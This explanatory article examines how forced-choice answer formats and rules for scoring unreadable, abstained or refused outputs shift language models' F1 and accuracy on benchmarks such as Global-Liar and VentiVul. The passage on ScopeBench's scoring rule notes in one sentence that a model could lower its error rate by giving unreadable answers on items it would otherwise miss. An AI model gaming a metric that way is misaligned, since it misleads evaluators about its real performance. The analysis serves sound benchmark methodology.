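# How forced-choice answer formats change the measured performance of language models on classification benchmarks

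## How a model's text becomes an F1 score

A classification benchmark is a set of test items with known correct labels, used to measure how well a system sorts things into classes. The items may be claims that are true or false, code with or without a security flaw, or images of different kinds of tissue. Classifiers built for a single task usually return a number for each class, but a large language model returns text. Researchers therefore have to write a question asking the model for a label, then use a program to find the label in its response. They can then compute a score such as F1, which combines false positives and false negatives in one figure.

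Many benchmarks use a forced choice, in which the model must return one of a fixed set of labels and cannot decline. This keeps scoring simple, but it can raise or lower the score even when the model's judgement of each item stays the same. The rule for handling replies that fit no label can have the same effect. A format artefact is a change in score caused by the response format or its scoring rather than by the model's judgement.

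### From prompt to score

Such benchmarks run in four steps, described in detail in *Concepts & Architecture*, part of the manual for lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source evaluation program. First, a template turns each item into a prompt. Second, the model generates text until it reaches a stopping point. Third, in answer extraction, a filter, often a regular expression (a search pattern for strings of characters), extracts a label from the text. Finally, a scorer compares that label with the correct one and aggregates the results over all items.

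Extraction can involve many rules. In *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether models know how widely a cultural norm applies, the program for one task looks for the word after "Label:" and searches the whole response for keywords if that field is missing. If it finds no label, a second pass over the saved text uses looser patterns that allow for bold type or visible reasoning around the answer. The researchers then asked the model again whenever a response still had no label, but this recovered nothing. Of the 21 models, 17 produced no unreadable answers.

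A benchmark's designers can force the choice at several points along this path. The simplest way is to put an instruction in the prompt. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models' output, used prompts such as "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." Models don't always follow such instructions. Most of the 25 models tested complied every time on this task, but one returned text that the parser could not map to either word on 11.4% of its calls.

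Designers can also leave out an "unsure" option or define another answer to include it. Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025), in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, asked models whether the abstract of a clinical study supports a claim. Their prompt reserves TRUE for positive support and assigns FALSE to everything else, including inconclusive results. A model therefore has to answer FALSE whether it classifies the evidence as inconclusive or as refuting the claim.

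During generation, constrained decoding blocks every token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the required format. The remaining method skips generation. In the yes/no example in lm-evaluation-harness' *Your First Task*, the task file fixes the options as "no" and "yes". The program computes the probability the model assigns to each as a continuation of the prompt and records the more probable one as the answer. If "yes" has a probability of 0.3% and "no" 0.2%, the recorded answer is "yes", although the model put 99.5% of its probability on other continuations. This method never produces an unreadable answer. According to the manual, a user can switch between this method and free generation on the same questions with a small change to the command, so two people can report results on the same benchmark when only one of them forced the choice.

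### Verdicts, abstentions, refusals and malformed answers

A model that writes freely can produce four kinds of output. A readable verdict can be mapped by the program to an allowed label. An abstention declines to choose, with a word such as "unclear" or "unknown", whether or not the prompt offers that option. A refusal declines the task itself, often because a provider's safety filter has stopped the reply. A malformed answer is a completed response from which the program cannot extract a label. An "unreadable answer" is any output that the program cannot map to an allowed label. An abstention such as "unclear" is therefore unreadable if the benchmark's parser accepts only "yes" and "no", but readable if "unclear" is also an allowed label.

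Bellibatlu and colleagues argue for counting refusals separately from malformed answers. They measure whether a model gives the same verdict when a question is reworded. They count a malformed answer as a disagreement, because the model completed a response, but exclude a refusal, because the provider halted the model before it reached a verdict. The distinction mattered most for one task, where models had to pick the more relevant of two passages from a medical collection. One Claude model refused 24.7% of the calls and gave malformed answers on another 22.4%, while a Gemini model did neither. If a scoring program combines the two categories, refusals appear as formatting errors. If it drops the refusals, it scores the model only on the questions the model didn't refuse, which are unlikely to be a random sample.

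Abstentions are harder to distinguish from malformed answers. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested models on sorting security threats into the six categories of a scheme called STRIDE. It classed labels outside the scheme, replies that stopped early, strings of symbols and blank replies as invalid. It grouped the word "none" with the blank replies, although a model might write it to mean that no category fits. It also discarded replies with a legible label when the accompanying explanation pointed to a different one. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a large collection of scanned documents, included a test on documents that belonged to none of the available categories. In that test, a label outside the permitted set, which the STRIDE study treated as invalid, counted as a correct rejection.

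### Precision, recall, accuracy and F1

Take a task with two classes and call one of them positive, usually the one that the test is looking for. A true positive (TP) is a positive item that the model labels positive, and a false negative (FN) is a positive item that it labels negative. A false positive (FP) is a negative item that it labels positive, and a true negative (TN) is a negative item that it labels negative. From these counts come the standard measures:

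- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of "positive" answers that are right
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of positive items that the model finds
- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all answers that are right
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall

F1 does not count true negatives, which makes it useful when negatives are plentiful and easy, but also makes the score depend on which class is called positive. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, note that swapping the classes can change the score by an arbitrary amount. F1 is also non-linear. On a test of 1,000 items, each answer changes accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, but its effect on F1 depends on all the other answers. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 items are positive and a model finds 15 of them with 5 false alarms.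 Its F1 is 75%. Ten more false alarms lower F1 to 60%, while accuracy falls only from 99% to 98%. Yoon and colleagues warn of this effect when prevalence, the share of items that are positive, is low. They add that a language model answering in words has no adjustable threshold for trading precision against recall.

With several classes, or when both classes of a two-way task matter, researchers often report macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. A second formula has the same name. It averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) found an early mention of this version in a 2009 paper by Sokolova and Lapalme. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that its value is never lower than the average of F1 scores and can be as much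 as 0.5 higher.

The two formulas for macro F1 can give very different scores when a classifier strongly favours one answer, as some models do under forced choice. In one of Opitz and Burst's examples, a classifier gives the label *a* to all 100 items of class *a* and to 10,000 of the 10,100 items of class *b*. The average of its two F1 scores is 2.0%, while the F1 computed from its average precision and average recall is 50.5%. Opitz and Burst recommend the average of F1 scores, and "macro F1" means that average from here on.

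### What an unreadable answer counts as

None of these formulas accounts for an answer that is neither positive nor negative, so evaluators have to choose how to score one. In an invented example, a test has 40 positive and 60 negative items. A model returns 30 true positives, 10 false positives, 5 false negatives and 40 true negatives. Its other 15 answers are unreadable, 5 on positive items and 10 on negative ones.

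| Rule for the 15 unreadable answers | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out (valid-only scoring) | 30 | 10 | 5 | 40 | 75.0% | 85.7% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Count them as "not positive" | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Default to "positive" | 35 | 20 | 5 | 40 | 63.6% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 73.7% |
| Count each one as an error (conservative scoring) | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 60.0% | 75.0% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

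The F1 score for the same 100 replies ranges from 66.7% to 80.0%, depending on the scoring rule. Another model with no unreadable answers and an F1 of 77% would rank above this one under every rule except valid-only scoring.

Counting an unreadable answer as "not positive" is less strict than it looks, because it credits the model with ten correct negatives that it never gave. Researchers often apply this rule without noticing, since it is built into any program that searches for "yes" and records everything else as "no". Counting unreadable answers as "positive" instead raises F1 only if the share of positives among the unreadable items is more than half of the F1 under the "not positive" rule. In the example, that share is 5 in 15, or 33.3%, and half of 75% is 37.5%, so the change lowers F1 slightly. If 6 of the 15 had been positive and 9 negative, with the readable answers unchanged, F1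 would have been higher with the "positive" default (75.0%) than with the "not positive" rule (74.1%). Half of F1 is also the threshold in Lipton and colleagues' main result, that a classifier with well-calibrated probabilities maximises F1 by answering "positive" whenever the probability of a positive is at least half of the best F1 it can reach.

An unreadable answer can be counted as an error in two ways. The table gives each one the wrong label, which turns the ten on negative items into false positives. Another common method records them under a third label, "invalid". Accuracy is 70% either way, but the second method raises F1 for the positive class to 75.0%, because an "invalid" on a negative item is not a false positive. The choice also affects macro F1. When scikit-learn's *f1_score*, which many researchers use, computes macro F1, it averages by default over every label that occurs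 in the correct answers or the predictions. "Invalid" then becomes a third class with an F1 of zero, and macro F1 in the example is 50.4%, compared with 75.6% when the average covers only the two real classes.

Published practice varies just as much. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which asked models to grade responsibility and blame on a four-step scale, used valid-only scoring, which excluded 1.51% of outputs. It also reported each model's share of valid outputs and warned that a model that seldom gives an extractable answer should not be judged on its agreement score alone. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models against current Australian clinical policy, also excluded unreadable replies, but calculated that the stricter rule would have lowered Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0%. It removed one model from its ranking after 67 of that model's 284 replies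 were empty.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* used conservative scoring, while acknowledging that this mixes accuracy with the ability to follow instructions. Out of 38,377 documents, one model gave 9 unreadable answers and Mistral 7B gave 2,771. Leaving out the documents with unreadable answers raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points. *ScopeBench* uses a rule that is not in the table. It keeps unreadable answers in the denominator of every rate but does not count them as errors of any type. In the invented example, this gives an error rate of 15%, compared with 17.6% under valid-only scoring and 30% under conservative scoring. This is the most lenient of the three rules for error rates, and a model could lower its error rate by giving unreadable answers on items it would otherwise have got wrong.

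Inspect's *Scoring Policy*, part of the documentation of the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, treats a failed output differently depending on which model produced it. If the model under test ignores the requested format, its answer is marked incorrect. If it returns nothing, or the scorer detects a refusal, the item is labelled "no answer", which also scores zero by default and stays in the denominator. If a second model does the grading and its verdict is unreadable, the item is excluded from the score. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat refusals the opposite way, and both rules suit their purpose. A refusal leaves the user without a correct answer, so it is fair to count it when measuring how often a model succeeds at a task, but it provides no information about whether two verdicts agree.

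When no rule for scoring unreadable answers is clearly right, the easiest safeguard is to compute the score under several. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) did this for 52,500 judgements, of which 94.2% were readable. The choice between counting the unreadable ones as positive, counting them as negative and dropping them changed a model's total error rate by less than 0.02 for five of the seven models, and by 0.061 at most. The failures were concentrated in the smallest model, where 23% of ratings were unreadable. The highest possible F1 comes from giving every unreadable item its correct label, and the lowest from giving every one the wrong label. In the invented example, F1 ranges from 66.7% to 82.4%, and the valid-only figure of 80.0% is close to the top.

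### What a guess is worth

Forcing a choice does away with many unreadable answers, but some of the labels that replace them will be guesses. The crudest guess is the same answer every time. If a share p of N items is positive and a model always answers "yes", it has pN true positives, (1 − p)N false positives and no false negatives, so that

F1 = 2pN / (2pN + (1 − p)N) = 2p / (1 + p).

A model that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 67% on a balanced test (p = 0.5), about 4% at a prevalence of 0.02, and 95% at 0.9. A model that always answers "no" scores zero at any prevalence. An F1 of 65% can therefore be very good or worse than always answering "yes", depending on how common the positive class is.

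Flach and Kull show in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* that a model that answers "yes" at random with probability q has an F1 of 2qp / (q + p), where p is the proportion of positive items. This score increases with q, so it is highest when the model always answers "yes". They conclude that the always-positive classifier is the baseline to beat. Lipton and colleagues also find that a classifier with no information about individual items maximises its expected F1 by calling all of them positive. They regard this as a drawback of the measure, since positive items are usually rare.

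Some papers use a weaker baseline than always answering "yes". *MoVa* (2025), a study of how models classify moral values in text, compares its results with a random classifier that answers "yes" as often as positives occur. Putting q = p in the formula gives this classifier an F1 of p, which is 19.2% for the label "liberty". Always answering "yes" would score 32.3%. The difference matters when a model strongly favors one answer. On the clinical claims in the study by Yoon and colleagues, a small Llama model had a recall of 97.6%, a precision of 33.8% and an F1 of 50.2%. Its reported accuracy of 49.1% implies that about 26% of the items were positive. At that prevalence, always answering "yes" gives an F1 of about 42%, only about 8 points below the model's.

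Accuracy needs a correction of its own. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of two-option questions and flips a coin on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/2 = (1 + k)/2,

so an accuracy of a corresponds to knowledge of k = 2a − 1. A model that knows 60% of the answers scores 80% under forced choice. If it may abstain and does so whenever it does not know, conservative scoring gives it 60% and valid-only scoring gives it 100%. Real models rarely divide so neatly into knowing and guessing, and a hunch that is right two times in three breaks the formula.

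F1 also depends on how a model guesses. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of the items in each class of a balanced yes/no test and guesses on the rest. Its F1 is 80% if it guesses "yes" and "no" equally often at random, 83.3% if it always guesses "yes", and 75.0% if it always guesses "no". Its accuracy is 80% in all three cases.

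## Fact-checking with and without an "unclear" option

In automated fact-checking, a model judges whether a claim is true. Some benchmarks accept only "true" or "false", while others also accept "unclear". In *Global-Liar*, Mirza, Coelho and colleagues (2024) tested both formats on the GPT models of 2023. They concluded that forcing a decision made the models less accurate, and advised practitioners to treat "unclear" as a separate class. But the counts in their paper imply that about three in four of the forced verdicts were correct, and that forcing a decision would have raised accuracy over the whole test.

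### The Global-Liar experiment

Global-Liar is a set of 600 statements from six world regions, half true and half false. The false statements come from fact-checks by the news agency AFP and the true ones from leading newspapers in each region. To compare answer formats, Mirza and colleagues used the 300 statements (150 true, 150 false) from before September 2021, when the models' training data ended. They tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

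The prompt told the model to act as a professional fact checker and to answer "false", "true" or "unclear" without explanation. Each model judged every statement five times, and its most frequent answer became its verdict. A program cleaned the replies and mapped any nonstandard label to the closest of the three. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the "unclear" option, the models gave a definite verdict on 99.4% of the statements. The other 39 outputs were "NA", which the researchers counted as wrong.

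For each model, the study put the statements that the model had called true or false when free to abstain into a "Baseline Set", and the remaining statements into an "Unclear Set". It compared the free answers on the Baseline Set with the forced answers on the Unclear Set, so the two formats were not tested on the same statements. For GPT-3.5 March, F1 was 89.8% on the Baseline Set and 59.3% on the Unclear Set. The average gap was 32 percentage points for the two GPT-3.5 versions and 16 points for the two GPT-4 versions.

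This comparison shows that the models did worse on statements they had found hard than on statements they had found easy. Whether forcing helps or harms depends on how a forced verdict compares with the answer it replaces. On the Unclear Set, that answer is "unclear", which is never correct in this benchmark because every statement is labelled true or false.

### One set of answers, five scores

Even when a model is free to abstain, its score depends heavily on how the evaluator treats "unclear". With that option, GPT-3.5 March correctly labelled 141 true statements and 61 false ones. It called 32 false statements true and no true statement false. It answered "unclear" on the other 66, of which 9 were true and 57 false. The table scores these answers in five ways, with "true" as the positive class.

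| Treatment of "unclear" | GPT-3.5 March | GPT-3.5 June | GPT-4 March | GPT-4 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, leaving it out (valid-only) | 89.8% | 87.0% | 91.3% | 90.7% |
| F1, counting it as "not true" | 87.3% | 83.0% | 88.7% | 77.0% |
| F1, counting it as the wrong label | 74.2% | 72.8% | 83.7% | 73.8% |
| Macro F1 over "true" and "false" | 72.6% | 71.9% | 85.3% | 82.1% |
| Macro F1 over all three labels | 48.4% | 47.9% | 56.9% | 54.8% |

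Mirza and colleagues report the top and bottom rows in the same table without explaining that the formulas differ. The three rows in between are not in their paper but can be calculated from its counts. The researchers warn in an appendix that leaving out uncertain statements "drastically inflates the metrics", but they still compare those inflated scores with the scores for forced answers.

The scores in the bottom row are so low because the average counts "unclear" as a third class with an F1 of zero, like "invalid" in the earlier example. The paper does not call these scores macro F1, but the three-label formula reproduces them to two decimal places for all four models, and for a fifth model that the researchers did not test with forced answers.

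Adding a class that can never be correct multiplies a macro F1 over K real classes by K/(K + 1). In a true/false test, this caps the score at 66.7%, and one abstention is enough to trigger the penalty. A model that judges 299 of the 300 statements correctly has a macro F1 of 99.7% if it gets the last one wrong, but only 66.6% if it answers "unclear" instead.

Scikit-learn applies this penalty by default, but a researcher can prevent it by using the *labels* parameter to list the classes that should count. If the list contains only "true" and "false", an abstention still counts as a missed true or false statement but doesn't add a third class. If the list contains all three labels, even a model that never abstains can't score above 66.7%, because a class that appears in neither the correct answers nor the predictions gets a zero by default.

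Von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem in *Ain't Nothing But a Survey?*, where they had language models sort about 5,000 German survey responses into 22 categories. They recorded unusable outputs as "NA" and counted them as errors, so that a model could not improve its score by skipping difficult responses, but left "NA" out of the macro average. With 22 real categories, including it would have lowered GPT-4o's best score without further training only from 0.71 to 0.68. Including an extra category like this lowers the average most in tests with two classes.

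Macro F1 also changes with the number of labels when all of them are real. In *From Articles to Premises* (2026), a study of evidence taken from fact-checking articles, a baseline that always gives the most common verdict has a macro F1 of 0.39 with two labels and 0.10 with five. A drop in macro F1 after a benchmark adds labels is therefore not evidence that the model has become worse at judging claims.

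### A 30-point gap between two different sets

The published F1 scores are precise enough to work out how many answers the models got right when forced to choose true or false. GPT-3.5 March had an F1 of 59.26% on its Unclear Set of 9 true and 57 false statements. The only whole-number counts that give this score are 8 true positives, 1 false negative, 10 false positives and 47 true negatives. The model was therefore right on 55 of the 66 statements, or 83.3%. On the other 234 statements, which it answered when "unclear" was allowed, it was right 86.3% of the time. The 3-point difference in accuracy between the two sets corresponds to a 30-point difference in F1.

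The reason is prevalence. True statements make up 60% of this model's Baseline Set but only 14% of its Unclear Set. F1 gives no credit for true negatives, and 47 of the 55 correct forced verdicts are true negatives. If a model labels a share t of the true statements and a share f of the false statements as "true", and a share p of all statements are true, then

F1 = 2pt / (p + pt + (1 − p)f).

When forced to choose between "true" and "false", GPT-3.5 March labelled 8/9 of the true claims and 10/57 of the false claims as "true". These rates give an F1 score of 59.3% at the Unclear Set's proportion of true claims. At the Baseline Set's proportion, they would give 88.7%, about one point below the score of the free answers. Scores on the two sets are not directly comparable, because always answering "true" would score 24% on the Unclear Set and 75% on the Baseline Set.

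The same reconstruction works for the other three models because each published score fits only one combination of counts. The first three rows below and the accuracy of the free answers on all 300 statements come directly from the paper. The other rows are calculated from its counts.

| | GPT-3.5 March | GPT-3.5 June | GPT-4 March | GPT-4 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements in the Unclear Set | 66 | 60 | 28 | 54 |
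| True statements among them | 9 | 15 | 9 | 42 |
| F1 of forced answers, Unclear Set | 59.3% | 53.7% | 77.8% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy of forced answers, Unclear Set | 83.3% | 68.3% | 85.7% | 64.8% |
| Accuracy of free answers, Baseline Set | 86.3% | 83.3% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy of free answers, all 300 | 67.3% | 66.7% | 81.7% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy with forced answers replacing "unclear", all 300 | 85.7% | 80.3% | 89.7% | 86.3% |
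| F1 with forced answers replacing "unclear", all 300 | 87.4% | 83.1% | 90.5% | 86.6% |

Prevalence has the opposite effect for GPT-4 June. It answered "unclear" mostly on true statements, which makes a high F1 easier to reach on its Unclear Set. At the prevalence of its Baseline Set, its forced answers would have scored 65.8% instead of 72.5%. The GPT-3.5 versions had the most trouble with the statements they had called unclear when performance is measured by F1, but GPT-4 June had the most when it is measured by accuracy, with a gap of 26 points between its two sets.

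The models abstained selectively. Across all four, the forced answers were right on 155 of 208 statements (75%), while the free answers on the Baseline Sets were right 88% of the time. But 75% is well above chance, so the models often abstained when they could have judged correctly. Offering the option may itself cause some abstentions, as the title of *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) suggests.

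### What forcing would have done to the whole test

Replacing each "unclear" with the model's forced answer raises GPT-3.5 March's accuracy from 67.3% to 85.7%. Accuracy could not have fallen, because "unclear" already counted as wrong. But coin flips would have raised it to only about 78%, so the model's forced answers were better than chance.

When "unclear" counts as "not true", removing the "unclear" option barely changes F1, which goes from 87.3% to 87.4%. That rule already counted the 57 abstentions on false statements as correct, so the 47 correct refutations that replace them don't raise F1. GPT-4 June, whose abstentions were mostly on true statements, gains almost 10 points under the same rule.

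These totals assume that a model would give the same verdicts on its Baseline Set under both prompts. Mirza and colleagues compared forced answers only on the Unclear Sets, so this assumption is untested. The "NA" outputs add further uncertainty, because an "NA" on a false statement may not have been counted as a false positive and would then be included among the apparent true negatives. The 39 "NA" outputs seem to be spread over several models and temperature settings (temperature controls the randomness of the output), since 39 is 0.6% of about 6,500 verdicts. Even if all 39 were on false statements in GPT-3.5 March's Unclear Set, the model's accuracy over the whole test would still have risen to 72.7%.

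An appendix says that GPT-4 June generally gains recall under the two-label prompt, by up to 12.5%, and loses over 35% in precision. But at temperature zero, the counts imply the reverse: precision rises from 83.6% on the Baseline Set to 92.6% on the Unclear Set, while recall falls from 99.1% to 59.5%. The most likely explanation is that the researchers swapped the names of the two measures. This would not change F1, because its formula treats precision and recall alike.

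The treatment of "unclear" also affects one of the paper's main findings, that GPT-4 became less accurate between March and June 2023. Accuracy fell by 7 points when "unclear" answers were counted as wrong, but by only about 3 points when forced answers replaced them. When each version was scored only on the statements it answered, the June version was a point ahead. Much of the apparent decline came from the June version answering "unclear" more often.

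### Later tests on more recent models

In a study a year later, *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, the same team (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) first tried to make the models choose between "true" and "false". The models gave "a wide range of unclear-like answers" in different formats, so the researchers added "unclear" to the prompt to make the replies easier to parse.

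The "unclear" option also had a large effect on the results. When GPT-4o could look up claims in Wikipedia, it was correct on 32.8% of 600 statements, which Coelho and colleagues described as worse than random guessing. But 396 of its answers were recorded as "unclear", including 12 that the researchers assigned because it ran out of permitted steps. That left 204 definite verdicts, which limited its accuracy to at most 34%. Of those verdicts, 197 were right.

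A random guesser never abstains, which makes it a poor comparison for a model that may. If GPT-4o had flipped a coin for each of its 396 "unclear" statements, its expected accuracy would have been 65.8%. The ranking of the models reverses too:

| Model with Wikipedia access | "Unclear" verdicts | Accuracy, all 600 | Accuracy, definite verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 396 | 32.8% | 96.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 285 | 48.5% | 92.4% |
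| LLaMA 3.3 | 24 | 80.2% | 83.5% |

The last column doesn't rank the models any more fairly, because GPT-4o answered about a third of the statements, presumably the easier ones, while LLaMA answered nearly all the statements. Only a run with forced answers could show which model judged the statements best.

*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on the same 95 claims in systems with and without an "uncertain" option. One system searched the web and had to choose an answer, and it got 93 claims right. Another could also use scholarly search and code execution, and it was allowed to abstain. It got 87 right and 2 wrong, and marked 6 as uncertain. Yang presents this as a trade-off in which the system answers slightly fewer claims to keep its answers reliable. Its accuracy on the claims it answered was 97.8%, compared with 97.9% for the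 forced-choice system on all claims.

Since the forced system made only two errors, it must have judged at least four of the six uncertain claims correctly. The systems differ in their tools as well as their labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the "uncertain" option. It does suggest that a capable model can often correctly judge claims on which a cautious version of it abstains. The abstaining system's reported macro F1 of 0.944 is consistent with averaging over two labels. If "uncertain" were counted as a third class, the same verdicts would have scored 0.63.

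A medical study matches the question more closely. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) had models judge each answer option from multiple-choice medical questions separately. The models judged the same options in two formats, one with only "true" and "false" and one that added "unknown". In one condition, the model also received a chain of reasoning built from a medical knowledge graph (a database of verified relations between concepts) and an instruction to use no other knowledge.

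| Test | Model | Forced accuracy | Accuracy with "unknown" counted as wrong | Accuracy when it answered | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedReason, no evidence | GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 87.8% | 89.7% | 97.9% |
| MedReason, with evidence | GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | 92.9% | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| MedReason, with evidence | DeepSeek-R1 | 93.7% | 90.6% | 94.0% | 96.4% |
| MedQA, no evidence | DeepSeek-R1 | 85.8% | 86.9% | 86.9% | 100.0% |

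When the models were given evidence, their forced-choice accuracy was about 3 points higher than their accuracy with "unknown" allowed and counted as wrong, and less than half a point lower than their accuracy on just the items they chose to answer. If their other verdicts stayed the same, the models were right on roughly 85% of the items they would otherwise have left as "unknown". This figure is less impressive given that always answering "false" would be right on about 75% of all items, since three of the four options in a typical question are false.

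In the last row, DeepSeek-R1 answered practically every MedQA item in both formats, yet its accuracy was 1.1 points higher with the three-label prompt. Rewording the prompt or rerunning the test can apparently shift the score by about a point without any abstentions, so small differences are weak evidence that the format matters.

### When "unclear" is the better answer

Mirza and colleagues also give reasons for allowing "unclear" that do not depend on their F1 comparison. They argue that many statements are hard to judge with a simple verdict, that models often lack the context to give one, and that a forced answer hides this difficulty from the user. Their results seem to support the point about missing context, since the models answered "unclear" more often on statements from after their training data ended.

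The point about subtlety fits Global-Liar less well. Its sample of statements that at least one model called unclear includes claims that are not subtle, such as the false claim that Russia requires its male citizens to practise polygamy and the true claim that Google released an Arabic version of a reading app. An "unclear" answer to such claims reflects the model's own knowledge, and a benchmark with only true and false statements can't give credit for that answer even when the model does lack the knowledge.

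Whether to force a verdict depends on how harmful an error is. Suppose a correct verdict is worth 1, "unclear" is worth 0 and a wrong verdict is worth −*c*. If a model would be right on a share *a* of the statements it calls unclear, forcing it to answer is better when *c* is less than *a*/(1 − *a*). On the reconstructed counts, this limit is 5 for GPT-3.5 March and about 1.8 for GPT-4 June. If a wrong verdict is ten times as bad as a correct one is good, it is better to let all four models abstain. For GPT-3.5 March, forcing would have added 47 correct refutations, but also 10 false claims declared true.

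Coelho and colleagues likewise regard calling a false claim unclear as a lesser error than calling it true. But abstaining may still do harm. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a language model's "unsure" answer influenced readers.

In other benchmarks, abstaining is the correct answer for some claims. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,738 claims from chatbot answers to questions about misinformation in Japan. Annotators labeled 559 of them "NotEnoughInfo", meaning that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted the claim. Macro F1 over three labels is appropriate here because a model can score well on all three, and it exposes a failure that might not show up in a two-label test. When the prompt included the whole chatbot answer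 that contained the claim, one model's share of "Supported" verdicts rose from 54% to 93%, and its macro F1 fell from 0.741 to 0.370.

The label also has a different meaning in such a test. "NotEnoughInfo" describes the evidence, and annotators can check it. In Global-Liar, "unclear" describes what the model knows, for which the benchmark has no correct answer. Pavlíček and colleagues tested the evidence-based label by replacing the relevant evidence for 300 claims with passages written for other claims. The systems still gave a definite verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. A prompt with only two labels would have required a verdict on every claim, so the researchers could not have measured how often the models gave one without relevant evidence.

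Even when the relevant evidence was restored and "not enough information" was the correct label for some claims, the ranking still depended mainly on how often the models chose that label. Of the 300 claims, 210 were supported or refuted by the evidence, 45 had too little information and 45 had conflicting evidence. A version of the Qwen 3.5 model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) judged 186 claims correctly, while a version with 27 billion judged only 156 correctly. The larger model chose "not enough information" 151 times, against 93 for the smaller one. When it chose another label, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the smaller model. These results don't show which model would do better under forced choice, because the two models gave other labels to different sets of claims.

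## Detecting software vulnerabilities when some answers cannot be read

In Global-Liar, half the statements were true, and the models gave a readable verdict on almost every statement they had to judge. When language models check real code for security flaws, however, few of the functions are vulnerable, and some models often fail to return their verdict in the required format. Under these conditions, counting every unreadable answer as an error can cut a model's F1 by more than half. Most of that loss comes from unreadable answers about code with no known flaw.

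### The VentiVul test

Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, built the test set VentiVul from 200 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, 100 in Linux and 100 in the Chromium browser. All became public on or after 1 May 2025, when the tested language models were already available, so the models are less likely to have seen the fixes in training.

For each vulnerability, the researchers took every function that the fix had changed. They labelled the version before the fix vulnerable and the version after it non-vulnerable, which gave 263 matched pairs. They then added 12,800 other functions from the same files, also labelled non-vulnerable. The full set has 13,326 functions, of which 263 (2.0%) are vulnerable.

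Lu and Lagaisse tested four open-weight models released between June 2024 and April 2025. Each model received one function at a time and had to label it "vulnerable" or "non-vulnerable" in a JSON object (a standard data format with named fields), with no option to abstain. One prompt contained only the question and the function, and a second added a few labelled examples. A third, the chain-of-thought prompt, included instructions to consider things like attacker-controlled input and missing checks before deciding.

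Even the chain-of-thought prompt required the reply to contain only the JSON object. The researchers limited replies to 384 tokens and did not repair or retry those that failed. A model that wrote out its analysis could therefore reach the limit before giving a label, which may explain why failures did the most damage with this prompt.

The researchers scored every run twice, once leaving out unreadable answers (valid-only) and once counting them as errors (conservative). Each cell below gives the valid-only F1 first and the conservative F1 second, in percent.

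| Model | Question only | With examples | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5.51 / 3.72 | 3.88 / 2.95 | 8.21 / 3.04 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.21 / 3.09 | 1.45 / 0.79 | 5.67 / 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 4.32 / 4.29 | 3.66 / 3.64 | 4.89 / 4.89 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 4.07 / 4.07 | 5.37 / 5.36 | 4.71 / 4.71 |

The scoring rule barely matters for DeepSeek and Mistral, which almost always returned a readable label. For the two Qwen models, it changes both their rankings and whether the chain-of-thought prompt seems to help. With that prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder ranks first of twelve by valid-only score but ninth by conservative score, and Qwen3 drops from second to eleventh. Compared with the plain question, the chain-of-thought prompt raises the valid-only F1 of both Qwen models by more than two points but lowers their conservative F1.

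### Why rare positives magnify the penalty

A hypothetical example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose a model correctly flags 40 of VentiVul's 263 vulnerable functions, misses the other 223 and raises 670 false alarms. Its F1 is 80/973, or 8.2%, close to Qwen2.5-Coder's best score. Now suppose some of its answers become unreadable, at the same rate for vulnerable and safe functions.

| Share of answers unreadable | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
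|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, leaving them out (valid-only) | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| F1, counting them as "not vulnerable" | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.1% | 8.0% |
| F1, counting them as "vulnerable" | 8.2% | 7.7% | 6.4% | 5.6% |
| F1, counting each as an error (conservative) | 8.2% | 7.2% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Accuracy, counting each as an error | 93.3% | 92.4% | 88.6% | 84.0% |

VentiVul has about 50 safe functions for every vulnerable one. If 10% of the answers are unreadable, conservative scoring therefore adds about 1,306 false positives, more than twice the 603 among the readable answers. Counting the unreadable answers as "not vulnerable" adds no false positives and misses only about four vulnerable functions that the model would have flagged.

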